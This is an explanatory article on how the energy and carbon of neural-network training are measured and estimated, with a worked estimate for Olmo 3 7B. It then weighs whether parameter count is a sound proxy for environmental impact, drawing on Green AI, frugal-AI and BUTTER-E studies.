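# Energy and carbon costs of training small and large neural networks, and whether model size is a sound proxy for environmental impact

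## How the energy and carbon of a training run are measured

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The network learns these numbers from examples in a process called training, which can take seconds on a laptop or months on thousands of processors. The processors use electricity, and most power grids emit carbon dioxide to generate it, so training nearly any network has some environmental impact. This impact drew wide attention around 2019, when Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues cited an estimate in *Green AI* (2019) that the computation behind leading results had grown 300,000-fold in six years. They asked researchers to treat efficiency as a goal alongside accuracy.

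Few developers publish how much energy their training runs use. Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, note that most publicly available models come with no climate figures and that makers of proprietary models rarely document any. Parameter counts are much easier to find, at least for models that anyone can download. People therefore tend to judge environmental impact by size, and assume that a model with 7 billion parameters is greener than one with 70 billion. Whether they are right depends on where the energy of training goes and how well anyone can measure it.

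### What a training step does

In the simplest kind of network, each connection between two units multiplies an incoming number by a parameter, and the receiving unit adds up the products. Layers of these units turn an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the word "cat". Before training, the parameters are random, and so is the output.

Training then repeats one cycle, usually many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the computer runs a batch of examples through the network and measures the error in the outputs. In the backward pass, it works back through the layers to calculate how a small change in each parameter would raise or lower that error. In the update, it shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error, then moves to the next batch.

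Every multiplication and addition in this cycle, and every transfer of a number between memory and processor, uses electricity to switch transistors. All of that electricity ends up as heat, which fans and chillers use more electricity to remove. Engineers count the arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOPs). For a transformer, the design behind today's language models, the usual rule is six FLOPs per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. By this rule, a model with 7 billion parameters that trains on 6 trillion tokens needs about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOPs. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) base their power estimates on a version of this rule in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*.

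The backward pass and the update also make training take longer than classification. Mavromatis, Katsaros and Khan, in *Computing Within Limits*, timed small image classifiers and found that most took about three times as long to train on 50,000 images as to classify the same number, though several designs did not fit this pattern.

### From GPU-hours to carbon

Most training runs on graphics processors, or GPUs, and the cluster's records show how many of them a job occupied and for how long. One GPU occupied for one hour is a GPU-hour. The rest is a chain of multiplications:

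energy (kWh) = GPU-hours × average power per GPU (kW) × server overhead × PUE

carbon (kg) = energy (kWh) × carbon intensity (kg per kWh)

Server overhead accounts for the equipment around the GPUs, such as ordinary processors, memory, network cards, switches and fans. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) accounts for the building. It is the data centre's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches its computers, so a PUE of 1.2 means that cooling and power losses take another 0.2 kWh for each kWh of computing. PUE does not cover server overhead, so a calculation that applies PUE directly to GPU energy leaves that overhead out. Morrison and colleagues did this in 2025 and called their figures a lower bound for that reason.

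A training run can draw less power than another and still use more energy if it takes longer. Newkirk and colleagues compare two trainings of the same image network, a ResNet with 60 million parameters, on one eight-GPU server. The server averaged 4.6 kW with batches of 512 images and 5.76 kW with batches of 4,096. But the small-batch run took 26.8 hours instead of 5.25, so it used 123 kWh, about four times the 30 kWh of the large-batch run. Its GPUs were busy only 36% of the time, probably because data arrived too slowly from memory.

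Carbon intensity is the amount of greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity, measured in carbon dioxide equivalent, which is the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. It varies so much between grids that GPT-3 and BLOOM, two language models of nearly the same size, had very different training emissions. There are two ways to calculate it. Location-based accounting uses the real mix of power stations on the local grid. Market-based accounting first counts the clean electricity that the company has bought under contract, which may come from a wind farm far away. The same run can therefore have large location-based emissions and market-based emissions close to zero, so readers need to know which method a published figure uses.

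The last item is embodied emissions, those from making the hardware. Accountants spread them over the hardware's working life and assign each run a share based on the hours it used. Morrison and colleagues start from 3,700 kg for an eight-GPU server, an estimate an earlier team had used for BLOOM, because NVIDIA, the dominant GPU maker, publishes no figure. That is 463 kg per GPU, or 0.013 kg per GPU-hour over four years of continuous use. If a GPU stood idle half the time, its embodied emissions per hour of work would double. Under location-based accounting, embodied emissions are usually a small share of the total. Their share grows when clean-power contracts are counted. Newkirk and colleagues cite an assessment of Google's own AI chips in which running the chips made up 90% of lifetime emissions, but 70% after counting such contracts.

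### Where the power figure comes from

A watt-meter between a machine and the wall socket measures all the power the machine draws. *A Curated List of Open-source Software-only Energy Efficiency Measurement Tools* (2026) describes such external readings as the usual ground truth, and software readings as estimates. But when several jobs share a machine, the meter gives only their combined power draw. In *Minibatch persistency, eight years later*, Fischetti (2026) used the GPU's own sensor to compare the energy consumed by different ways of training a 49-million-parameter language model, and used a reading of the whole machine only to judge how much the sensor missed.

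That sensor sits on the GPU's circuit board, and any program can read it through software that NVIDIA supplies. It is less accurate than many researchers have assumed. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, checked more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs against an external meter and found an error of about 5%, whereas NVIDIA's documentation specified 5 watts. On the A100 and H100, which developers have used heavily for training, the sensor sampled power during only a quarter of the run time, and readings for the same short program ranged from 80 to 200 W. Partial sampling matters most for brief experiments, because over weeks of training the resulting errors should largely average out, unless the training steps repeat in time with the sensor's sampling. Tests in *PowerSensor3* (2025) found that NVIDIA's newer instantaneous reading agreed reasonably well with an external sensor,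 while the older averaged reading was useless for a short task.

A larger problem for whole-run estimates is that the GPU sensor covers only the GPU, and the rest of the energy used is not a fixed fraction. *Fine-Grained Energy Prediction For Parallellized LLM Inference With PIE-P* (2025) reports that predictions of a whole machine's energy from the GPU reading alone, made while the machine ran language models, were off by 28% to 44% on average, depending on the model. Pretraining is a steadier load than answering queries, so assuming a constant overhead is probably safer there, but it is still an approximation.

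Software trackers automate the reading. The best known, CodeCarbon, reads the sensors in the GPU and the main processor at short intervals, adds up the energy and multiplies it by the carbon intensity of the local grid. Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, checked it against a household energy meter, using a camera to record the display, while running 50 models of 2 million to 23 billion parameters on one workstation. CodeCarbon's figures were always 20–30% too low because it cannot measure the energy used by the power supply, the cooling or the peripherals. *The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED* (2026), on AI in education research, cites a separate check by Kocher and colleagues that also found a shortfall of about 20%. It also notes that CodeCarbon substitutes half the rated maximum power when it cannot read the hardware, which users can easily miss. An error that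 is always in the same direction can be corrected, and Fischer suggests building a constant into the tools. But Fischer tested only finished models in use, on a single machine, so the 20–30% figure would need checking before being applied to a training cluster.

When there are no power readings, estimators multiply the chip's rated maximum power, or thermal design power, by the GPU-hours. Outsiders often have no alternative, and Meta has used the method for its own Llama models. It assumes that the hardware runs at full power throughout. Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat the rated maximum as an upper bound and assume 60–80% of it in practice. Newkirk and colleagues measured eight-GPU H100 servers rated at 10.2 kW, and even the most demanding training jobs averaged no more than 76% of that. Estimates from rated power differed from the measured values by 27–37%, compared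 with 11.4% for their own model, which uses the FLOPs each server performs.

Rated-power estimates can also be too low. In Fischer's tests, the calculator's standard value for the graphics card was 300 W, but the whole workstation drew up to 534 W, and the estimates ranged from 40% below the metered value to 40% above it. In *How to use model architecture and training environment*, del Rey, Martínez-Fernández and colleagues (2023) took measurements while training image classifiers and judged the popular calculators unreliable, including one that scales rated power by how busy the GPU is. They found that power does not always rise linearly with GPU use and that their own methods were at least twice as precise.

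### The pretraining of Olmo 3 7B

The Allen Institute for AI has published an unusually full account of the energy used by Olmo 3, its family of open language models. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) logged GPU power at intervals of less than a second. Pretraining is the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. For the 7-billion-parameter version, it covered 6 trillion tokens and took 234,475 GPU-hours on H100s in Texas. The average power works out at about 621 W per GPU, within the 620–649 W they report for pretraining in general.

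The GPUs used 234,475 GPU-hours × 0.621 kW, or 146 MWh. Multiplying by 1.74 for server overhead gives 253 MWh, and multiplying that by a PUE of 1.2 gives 304 MWh. Austin Energy, the local utility, reports 0.332 kg of carbon dioxide per kWh, which gives 101 tonnes.

The factor of 1.74 is the least certain number in the calculation. The research organisation Epoch AI got it by multiplying 1.53, for the rest of the server, by 1.14, for switches and other equipment outside the server. Epoch AI took both figures from NVIDIA's specifications and reference design for the newer GB200 system, and meant them for a data centre at peak load. Olmo 3 trained on older H100 servers, and the calculation is for average load.

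Measurements by Newkirk and colleagues can be used to check this estimate. The highest average power they recorded was 7.79 kW, for a server training a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, and it includes all the components inside the server. The Olmo run used the equivalent of 29,309 server-hours. Applying Epoch AI's factor of 1.14 for equipment outside the servers and the same PUE gives 312 MWh, within 3% of the published figure. The agreement is partly luck, since the models and machines differ, but it suggests that 1.74 is roughly right for this kind of run. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

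| Assumption about power | Energy (MWh) | Carbon (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Measured GPU power, 621 W, with server overhead | 304 | 101 |
| Rated GPU power, 700 W, with server overhead | 343 | 114 |
| 60–80% of rated GPU power, with server overhead | 206–274 | 68–91 |
| Measured GPU power, no server overhead | 175 | 58 |
| Rated GPU power, no server overhead | 197 | 65 |
| Measured server power, 7.79 kW | 312 | 104 |
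| Rated server power, 10.2 kW | 409 | 136 |

All rows use a PUE of 1.2 and a carbon intensity of 0.332 kg per kWh. Using the GPUs' rated 700 W instead of their measured power raises the estimate by 13%, a fairly small error because pretraining keeps the GPUs close to their limit. Leaving out server overhead lowers the estimate by 43%. The two errors partly cancel, but an estimate with both is still a third too low. The table's emissions estimates for the same run range from 58 to 136 tonnes.

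Embodied emissions, at 0.013 kg per GPU-hour, add about 3 tonnes. If the developers had bought enough wind power to match the run's electricity use, they could have reported market-based emissions near zero, and those 3 tonnes would have been almost the whole footprint. The 101 tonnes is closer to a location-based figure, although Austin Energy's number covers one supplier's electricity, not the whole Texas grid. The 101 tonnes also covers only one stage of one model. Experiments and discarded runs took 82% of the GPU-hours used to build the Olmo 3 family.

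### Where size enters

GPU-hours, power and carbon intensity give the cost of a run that has already happened. To see why one model needs more GPU-hours than another, it helps to go back to *Green AI*, where Schwartz and colleagues wrote the cost of producing a result R as

Cost(R) ∝ E · D · H

E is the computation needed to process one example, D is the number of training examples, and H is the number of experiments that developers run to choose the settings. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is a simplification. For instance, it leaves out repeated passes over the same data, and changing the settings can change E.

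Parameter count enters the formula only through E. For a language model, E is roughly six FLOPs per parameter per token, or 42 billion FLOPs per token for a model the size of Olmo 3 7B. This link is loose. Schwartz and colleagues point out that networks with similar numbers of parameters often need different amounts of computation, depending for example on whether they are deep or wide. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, so E depends on the active parameters, those that a token uses, and the total parameter count can be several times larger.

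Nothing about a model's size fixes D or H. Schwartz and colleagues give an early example of what D can do. BERT-large, a language model from Google, trained on 3 billion pieces of words and occupied 64 of Google's AI chips for four days. XLNet had a similar architecture but trained on 32 billion pieces, and it occupied 512 of the chips for two and a half days, which is five times as many chip-days. (Its training objective was also more expensive, so the data do not explain all of the difference.)

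Parameter count is used as a proxy for environmental cost because it is easy to find, while the cost itself is hard to observe. It can be used to rank models or to estimate their footprints, and each use needs its own test. For ranking, the model with more parameters must have the larger footprint, which is all that someone choosing the greener of two models needs to know. For estimating, footprint must grow with size at a known rate, though not necessarily one to one, so that a person can work out the footprint of a 70-billion-parameter model from that of a 7-billion one.

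If two models share a design, training text, chip type and power grid, size should be a fairly good proxy on both tests, because only E differs between them. If the amount of text varies, size may not even rank the models correctly. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens would need about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOPs, while a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 6 trillion tokens would need about 2.5 × 10²³.

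Measurement error limits both tests. If results from different methods differ by 30 or 40%, the choice of method can easily reverse the order of two models with similar footprints, though it cannot hide a tenfold gap. The proportion test is more sensitive to error, because some errors change with model size. In Fischer's experiments, estimates based on a fixed rated power were too high for the smallest models, which left the hardware partly idle, and too low for the largest. Footprints calculated this way would understate the effect of size.

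## The argument for small models and small datasets

Parameter count determines only one factor in the energy used in training, the amount of computation per example. Many researchers still recommend training smaller models on less data as the way to reduce AI's environmental footprint.

1. A bigger model needs more computation for every example it processes.
2. Developers train bigger models on more examples and run more experiments to tune them.
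3. Each further increase in size, data or experiments brings a smaller gain in accuracy than the last.
4. Many useful tasks do not need the extra accuracy, or get none from a bigger model.

Therefore, developers who choose smaller models and datasets will cut the footprint and lose little of value.

No single author puts this argument in quite this form. The points about cost and shrinking gains come mainly from Schwartz and colleagues in 2019, and later critics did most to develop the point about tasks. Developers tend to train big models on big datasets, but a model's size does not determine how much data it is trained on.

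### From Green AI to the critique of scale

Schwartz and colleagues gave the name "Red AI" to research that uses massive computation to get better results. They argued that performance rises at best logarithmically with a model's complexity, so each equal gain needs a model several times larger than the last. For example, the image classifier ResNeXt needed almost 35% more computation per image than its predecessor, ResNet, and was 0.5% more accurate on ImageNet, a standard test of recognizing objects in photographs. They described the same pattern for data, citing a Facebook project that trained on up to 3.5 billion Instagram images, and for experiments, citing a Google project that trained more than 12,800 networks in search of a better design.

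"Green AI" also examined 60 papers from three leading conferences. At each conference, at least 75% of the papers aimed to improve accuracy, and at two of them, only 10% and 20% reported a new efficiency result.

The paper "Green AI" proposed something milder than a preference for small models. It called Red AI valuable and asked for Green AI as an option beside it. Researchers would publish a "price tag" for finding, training and running each model, and plot accuracy against computation and training-set size. Reviewers would give credit for efficiency. The paper also praised the release of pretrained models, including large ones, because it saves other people from training their own.

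In *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2025) disputed that scale is what drives progress and that all interesting problems need large models. They estimated that the parameter counts of the largest notable models doubled about every five months between 2018 and 2024, faster than hardware improved.

Varoquaux and colleagues' main evidence is six plots of performance against scale, drawn from public benchmarks on medical images, object detection, scene parsing, tabular data, text embedding and language understanding. In each, performance rises with scale and then flattens. A 0.7 GB model can do well at object detection, while scene parsing, which labels every region of an image, may need 3 GB. At two bytes per parameter, which they assumed for these two tasks, that is about 350 million and 1.5 billion parameters.

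The plots support the point about shrinking gains, with some reservations. Their horizontal axes show memory or time, not energy. The curves follow the 75th percentile of published models at each size because there were too few models to trace the best ones reliably. The models also differ in training data, method and date, and scores vary as much among models of similar size as between sizes. Varoquaux and colleagues also criticise benchmarks as poor stand-ins for real use. If they are right, a benchmark curve, whether flat or rising, is weak evidence about whether scale still helps.

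Varoquaux and colleagues' direct comparisons on particular tasks are more convincing. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, did as well as deep learning at predicting whether epilepsy surgery will stop a patient's seizures, and also in a well-known study of hospital records. On tables of the kind that businesses keep, methods based on decision trees gave better predictions than neural networks and trained much faster. A robot that can serve dishes relied on an image network with only 11 million parameters. These are specific tasks, and the medical ones often have little data, which makes it easier for a large model to fit the noise. Varoquaux and colleagues grant that scale is useful in some cases.

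### Frugal AI

Frugal AI turns this critique into a rule for choosing systems. *Frugal Machine Learning for Energy-efficient, and Resource-aware Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines the field as building models that work well with limited computation, data, memory and energy. This field is broader than TinyML, which designs models for microcontrollers and similar devices. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026), a white paper for the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, proposes that an organisation first fix what the task requires, then ask whether it needs AI at all, and only then pick the smallest model that meets the requirement with a verified safety margin. It also calls for a cap on total resource use, since cheaper AI may lead people to use more of it.

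da Silva Barros, Giroire and colleagues (2025), in *Small is Sufficient*, estimated what such choices could save worldwide. They compared the size, performance and popularity of models for the most common AI tasks. Moving users to smaller models of similar quality would cut AI's energy use by 27.8%, or 31.9 TWh in 2025, with savings of 1% to 98% depending on the task. In speech recognition, the best model was 14 times the size of their efficient choice and scored only 7.8% higher. Mathematical reasoning was different, because larger models were still bringing large gains.

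The estimate covers running models, not training them. Switching to a small model saves no training energy if both models have already been trained. The switch lowers training emissions only if developers respond by training fewer large models.

### Training on less data

The evidence for smaller datasets is thinner. In *How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?*, Pérez-Mayos, Ballesteros and Wanner (2021) studied the MiniBERTas, 12 language models that other researchers had trained on between 1 million and 1 billion words. They fine-tuned the models (trained them a little further) to label parts of speech, work out the grammatical structure of sentences (parsing) and recognise paraphrases. They also estimated the carbon emitted in developing each group of models.

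| Training words | Parameters | Training runs | Estimated CO₂e (kg) | Parts of speech | Parsing | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 45 million | 25 | 2.6 | 91.69 | 65.45 | 79.44 |
| 10 million | 125 million | 25 | 26 | 94.42 | 79.93 | 84.78 |
| 100 million | 125 million | 25 | 264 | 95.53 | 83.97 | 87.57 |
| 1 billion | 125 million | 10 | 1,057 | 96.03 | 85.73 | 89.59 |

The last step, from 100 million words to 1 billion, quadrupled the estimated emissions and added between 0.5 and 2 points to each score. Emissions would have risen tenfold if the developers had run as many experiments at the largest size. Whether 2 points is a small gain depends on the use. On paraphrases, that gain meant about a sixth fewer errors. Models trained on less data matched or beat the 1-billion-word models on three of six groups of grammar tests.

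The emissions in the table are estimates, although the gains were measured. Pérez-Mayos and colleagues took a published figure for RoBERTa, a model of the same design trained on 30 billion words, and scaled it down in proportion to the number of words. The table therefore assumes that less data means less energy, so it can't be used to test that claim. Training on a small dataset many times over can use as much energy as training on a large one once. The scaling also ignores model size, so the estimates for the 45-million-parameter models are not reduced to reflect their smaller size. If the estimates are even roughly right, though, the three larger groups are evidence against judging footprint by size, because they have identical parameter counts and their estimated emissions differ by a factor of 40.

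In *Data-Centric Green AI*, Verdecchia, Cruz and colleagues (2022) trained six standard algorithms to detect spam in a collection of 5,574 text messages and estimated the energy used with CodeCarbon. They varied the share of messages from 10% to 100% and, in a separate experiment, the share of features (mostly word frequencies) over the same range. They ran each setting 30 times in random order.

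Using fewer messages reduced energy use by up to 92.16% for the random forest, which combines many decision trees and benefited most, and by up to 61.72% for the algorithm that benefited least. Using fewer features reduced energy use by up to 75.8%, generally with little effect on accuracy. But the random forest was also the most accurate algorithm, and its accuracy fell as messages were removed. The accuracy of AdaBoost, which also combines many simple classifiers, showed no relation to the number of messages.

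None of the six algorithms is a neural network, and all of them used very little energy. A full run of the random forest used about 2 joules, which a 10-watt bulb uses in a fifth of a second. The choice of algorithm mattered more than the amount of data, and the most demanding algorithm used almost 200 times as much energy as the least demanding. The experiment supports the general expectation that less data means less work. But it gives no reason to expect that a language model trained on 90% less text would keep its abilities, and the MiniBERTa scores suggest that it would not.

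### A small model on a narrow task

Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) provide good evidence that a small model can be enough. Their paper, *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, tests models on relation extraction, in which a model reads a sentence with two marked names and picks the relationship between them, such as employee and employer. A 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, fine-tuned on examples of the task, scored an average of 0.83 out of 1 over seven benchmarks, against 0.69 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 0.66 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. A Qwen2.5 model with six times as many parameters, fine-tuned in the same way, scored 0.82.

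The comparison favoured the small model, which had trained on up to 200,000 examples of the task, while the two large models received only instructions and ran at their default settings. Christou and Tsoumakas say that small models are not intrinsically stronger, and credit the result to training on the task. An older type of language model, trained on the same kind of examples, also beat both large ones. So the finding supports the fairly narrow rule that a small model can be the better choice when the task is well defined and enough labelled examples exist.

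The study reported computing time but did not measure energy. Each fine-tuning run for the smaller models took about 16 hours on one consumer graphics card. At the card's rated 450 W, a run uses about 7 kWh, not counting the rest of the computer. The whole study, with 30 fine-tuned versions and a follow-up experiment, took about 650 GPU-hours, or roughly 290 kWh on the same basis. Both figures leave out the original training of the Qwen models, which someone else had already done.

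### Energy per example, total energy and harm

Advocates of small models often conflate three claims that need separate evidence: that a small model uses less energy per example, that it uses less energy in total, and that it does less harm.

The argument for small models is safest when it rests on energy per example. Of two networks with the same design, the larger does more arithmetic for each example. Schwartz and colleagues, among others, warned that this rule can fail across designs. They considered several ways to measure the work behind a result. Carbon emissions depend on the local grid, electricity use on the hardware, and running time on both the hardware and whatever else the machine is doing. Parameter count avoids these problems and tracks how much memory a model needs. But AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has more parameters than ResNet and needs far fewer operations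 per image.

They therefore recommended counting floating-point operations. The count follows directly from the calculations a model performs, does not depend on the machine, and correlates strongly with running time. They acknowledged that it leaves out the energy used by memory, and that two programs for the same model can do very different amounts of work. They also noted that making a model smaller often makes it run longer. Their paper, the best-known early case for greener AI, thus advises against using parameter count as the main measure of efficiency.

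Even when the larger of two models uses more energy, the difference in size can badly overstate the difference in energy use. Da Silva Barros and colleagues list two image classifiers with 21 million and 305 million parameters. The larger has about 14.5 times as many parameters but used 2.9 times as much energy to run.

A smaller model is certain to use less total energy only if the amount of training data, the number of experiments, the number of users and how often they use the model all stay the same. Developers now train some small models on very large datasets. The argument for small models assumes that these factors stay the same because large models and large datasets have usually gone together.

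The claim that larger systems do more harm extends beyond energy use. Rehak (2024) states it most directly in *On the (im)possibility of sustainable artificial intelligence*, writing that "small AI is beautiful AI" and that the damage to sustainability grows with the size of a system. According to Rehak, that damage includes energy use, mining, electronic waste, badly paid data work and the concentration of control in a few companies. Varoquaux and colleagues add the pressure to collect ever more personal data.

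Some of these harms probably do grow with size, since only a few companies can afford to train the largest models. But they do not result from energy use, so saving energy does not remove them. Small models can still be used for surveillance, and clean electricity can power the training of large ones. Ravindran and colleagues concede that an efficient system can be unjust and that a system run locally can waste energy. A reader who worries about concentrated power may have good reason to prefer small models even when they save no electricity.

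### Abilities that appeared with scale

Defenders of large models reply that some abilities have appeared only with scale, so a small model cannot replace a large one, however little energy it uses. Ravindran and colleagues summarise the dispute. Some researchers found that abilities appear abruptly beyond a threshold. For example, chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, began to help at around 10²³ FLOPs of training. Others replied that the jumps are partly an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring, and that smoother measures show steadier improvement. Later surveys have disputed that reply.

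This threshold is measured in training computation rather than model size, and pretraining Olmo 3 7B, at about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOPs, passes it. Ravindran and colleagues also describe a laboratory case of sudden learning called grokking, in which a network with about 100,000 parameters memorises its examples and then, after much longer training, abruptly works out the general rule. Both cases suggest that "scale" in this debate often means more training, which a small model can also have, though it uses more energy. They do not prove that small models can acquire every ability of large ones.

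The case for small models is harder to make for open research problems. Choosing the smallest sufficient model works when someone can say in advance what is sufficient, and nobody could do that for the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. OpenAI's 2026 result on them took around 10,000 AI agents and 88 hours. Ravindran and colleagues answer that such computation should count as a one-time, disclosed expenditure, and that developers should then transfer the methods it finds to tools that need less computation.

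In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large "teacher" model. This gives many users capable reasoning at much lower energy per query, but the improvements still depend on the teacher. Counting only the small model's own training run therefore leaves out part of the energy used to make it capable.

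## The BUTTER-E measurements of fully connected networks

Some very small networks are exceptions to the safest claim for small models, which is that they use less energy per example. In *Measuring the Energy Consumption and Efficiency of Deep Neural Networks*, Tripp, Perr-Sauer and colleagues (2024) present BUTTER-E, a dataset of electricity measurements from tens of thousands of training runs at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory. All the networks were fully connected, meaning that every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. Over a wide range of sizes, bigger networks used about the same energy per example, and the smallest network that could do a task rarely took the least energy to train.

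### The experiment

The networks had from 32 (2⁵) to about 34 million (2²⁵) parameters, with each size roughly double the one before. Tripp and colleagues built them in 14 depths, from 2 to 20 layers, and in eight shapes. In some shapes every layer had the same width, and in others the layers narrowed or the first was much wider than the rest. The 13 public datasets each held between 240 and about 106,000 examples, and the tasks included grading wine and recognising handwritten digits.

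The grid repeats the central part of an earlier study, *The BUTTER Zone* (Tripp, Perr-Sauer and colleagues, 2022), which recorded how well 483,000 training set-ups learned but not how much energy they used. Most runs in both studies lasted 3,000 epochs, or complete passes through the training data.

Each run had a server to itself. All the servers had two 18-core Intel processors, and some also had two NVIDIA V100 GPUs. A watt-meter built into each server recorded the server's total power once a minute, excluding cooling. According to *A Beginner's Guide to Power and Energy Measurement and Estimation* (2024), a manual from the same laboratory, the runs took from about 30 minutes to 16 hours. One reading a minute is enough to total the energy of runs that long, but too coarse to show what happens within an epoch.

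The servers also differed in idle power. One type with extra memory and storage drew 168 W more than another with the same processors, which adds 605 kJ in an hour. Runs used between about 30 kJ and about 20 MJ (5.6 kWh), so Tripp and colleagues subtracted the differences in idle power before comparing them.

The reported number of runs varies. The abstract of the 2024 paper and the page for the *BUTTER-E* dataset give 63,527. The body of the paper gives 41,129, as does the version that the laboratory later issued as a technical report (Tripp, Perr-Sauer and colleagues, 2026). The lower figure is better because the paper accounts for it in detail. Tripp and colleagues discarded 906 of the 41,129 runs because of missing or implausible data, leaving 40,223 for analysis.

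### Energy per epoch and per example

Energy per epoch rose linearly with the number of training examples. Each additional example typically added 9.47 mJ per epoch on a GPU server and 6.16 mJ on a server without GPUs. Doubling the dataset roughly doubles the energy if the number of epochs stays the same. The carbon estimates for the MiniBERTa language models relied on a similar assumption, and the BUTTER-E measurements give it some support, though for much simpler networks.

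Huber, Kieckhefen and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training*, found nearly the same relation in a larger system. They trained the image classifier ResNet-50 on sets of photographs of different sizes, adding GPUs in proportion to the data. With four or more GPUs, a complete training run used about 0.0235 Wh per photograph in the set, for sets of 20,000 to 1.28 million photographs.

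On the GPU servers, energy per example barely rose until the networks reached about 2²⁰ (roughly a million) parameters, and then it rose roughly linearly with the number of parameters. A network with 500 parameters therefore used about as much energy per example as one with 500,000. On the servers without GPUs, energy per example rose slowly at first, then linearly from about the same size.

Depth also affected energy use. On the servers without GPUs, 20-layer networks typically used 9.94 mJ per example, compared with 3.02 mJ for 2-layer networks. GPUs used more energy than CPUs on shallow networks and less on deep ones.

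### Why the curve bends at a million parameters

Tripp and colleagues attribute the bend mainly to the GPU's cache, a small, fast memory on the processor chip. The V100 has 6 MiB of shared cache, enough for about 1.57 million parameters at 4 bytes each. The network with 2²⁰ parameters needs 4 MiB and fits. The next size up needs 8 MiB, so the GPU has to keep fetching parameters from its main memory, which is off the chip.

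The backward pass overflows the cache at a somewhat smaller network size than the forward pass, because it also stores a gradient for every parameter, which gives the direction in which to shift that parameter. At 8 bytes per parameter, the cache is full at about 786,000 parameters, or fewer once it also holds each layer's outputs. The tested sizes were too far apart for Tripp and colleagues to separate the effects of the two overflows.

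Fetching data from outside the chip does cost more. Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TokenJoule*, use published measurements of a newer GPU, the A100, which put the cost at about 105 picojoules per byte from main memory and 38 from the shared cache. (A picojoule is a trillionth of a joule.)

Simple arithmetic suggests, however, that the cache is only part of the explanation. A batch of 256 examples uses about 2.4 J at 9.47 mJ per example, as much as an idle GPU server uses in 6.5 milliseconds. Reading 4 MiB of parameters from main memory instead of the cache adds about 0.3 mJ at the A100's energy use per access, which is thousands of times less. It also adds little time, since a V100 can read 4 MiB from main memory in about 5 microseconds. Most of the energy for networks this small probably goes to work that hardly depends on network size, such as starting programs on the GPU and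 preparing each batch, while the whole server draws power.

Energy use that grows with network size shows up only when it is large enough to matter beside that fixed amount, and some of it has little to do with the cache. For example, each of the two GPUs held its own copy of the network, so they had to combine their gradients after every batch. That traffic grows with the number of parameters, and the energy model in the paper has no separate term for it. The servers without GPUs also give reason to doubt the cache explanation. Their largest cache holds 24.75 MiB per processor, four times as much as the V100's, yet their linear increase began at about the same size. Testing the explanation directly would require running the same networks on GPUs with different amounts of cache, but the study used only one GPU model.

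Small networks also leave much of a GPU's arithmetic capacity unused. In *Modeling Energy Consumption in Deep Learning Architectures Using Power Laws*, Zoubeirou a Mayaki and Charpenay (2025) studied transformers and two older designs for processing sequences. They described the share of a GPU's peak speed that an operation reaches as

η = η_max (1 − e^(−k·c^α))

Here c is the number of FLOPs in the operation, η_max is the highest share of peak speed it can reach, and k and α set how quickly it approaches that share. Small operations run far below peak speed, and efficiency rises with size until it levels off. One example compares a 6-layer transformer with a 12-layer one whose layers are 1.5 times as wide. The larger model has about 4.5 times as many parameters in its layers, but its estimated energy per epoch is only 2.2 times as high (79 J against 36 J).

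### The cheapest network for a given target

A developer usually wants a network that reaches a certain quality, and the number of epochs needed also depends on size. Tripp and colleagues measured quality by test loss, the error on examples held back from training, where lower is better. They matched their energy measurements to the learning curves from the 2022 study to work out how much energy each network needed to reach a given loss:

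energy to target = epochs needed × examples per epoch × energy per example

In the 2022 study, Tripp and colleagues found that larger networks generally reached their best loss in fewer epochs, with diminishing returns. The inverse cube root of the number of epochs rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count. More parameters therefore reduce the first factor in the equation but, above a certain size, increase the last.

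The table shows an invented case in which each doubling in network size cuts the epochs needed by 15%. Energy per training example stays flat up to a million parameters, then doubles with each doubling in size. FLOPs and energy are in relative units, with the million-parameter network set at 1 per training example.

| Parameters | Epochs needed | FLOPs per example | Energy per example | Total FLOPs | Total energy |
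|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 1,000 | 0.25 | 1 | 250 | 1,000 |
| 500,000 | 850 | 0.5 | 1 | 425 | 850 |
| 1 million | 723 | 1 | 1 | 723 | 723 |
| 2 million | 614 | 2 | 2 | 1,228 | 1,228 |
| 4 million | 522 | 4 | 4 | 2,088 | 2,088 |

The smallest network does the least arithmetic but uses 38% more energy than the million-parameter one. Beyond a million parameters, the reduction in epochs is too small to offset the increase in energy per example.

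In almost every combination of dataset, shape and depth, Tripp and colleagues found that the energy needed to reach a given loss fell as networks grew, until one of the main sets of working data just filled a cache or slightly overflowed it. Beyond that size, the energy rose. The network that used the least energy was nearly always within a factor of two of the size at which the overflow began. On the V100, the relevant data were usually those for the backward pass, which suggests an optimum of very roughly 800,000 parameters. A developer choosing by FLOP count would have picked a much smaller network.

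This result does not depend on the cache explanation being complete. If energy per example stays flat and then rises as networks grow, and larger networks need modestly fewer epochs, the network that takes the least energy to train will be near the size at which energy per example starts to rise.

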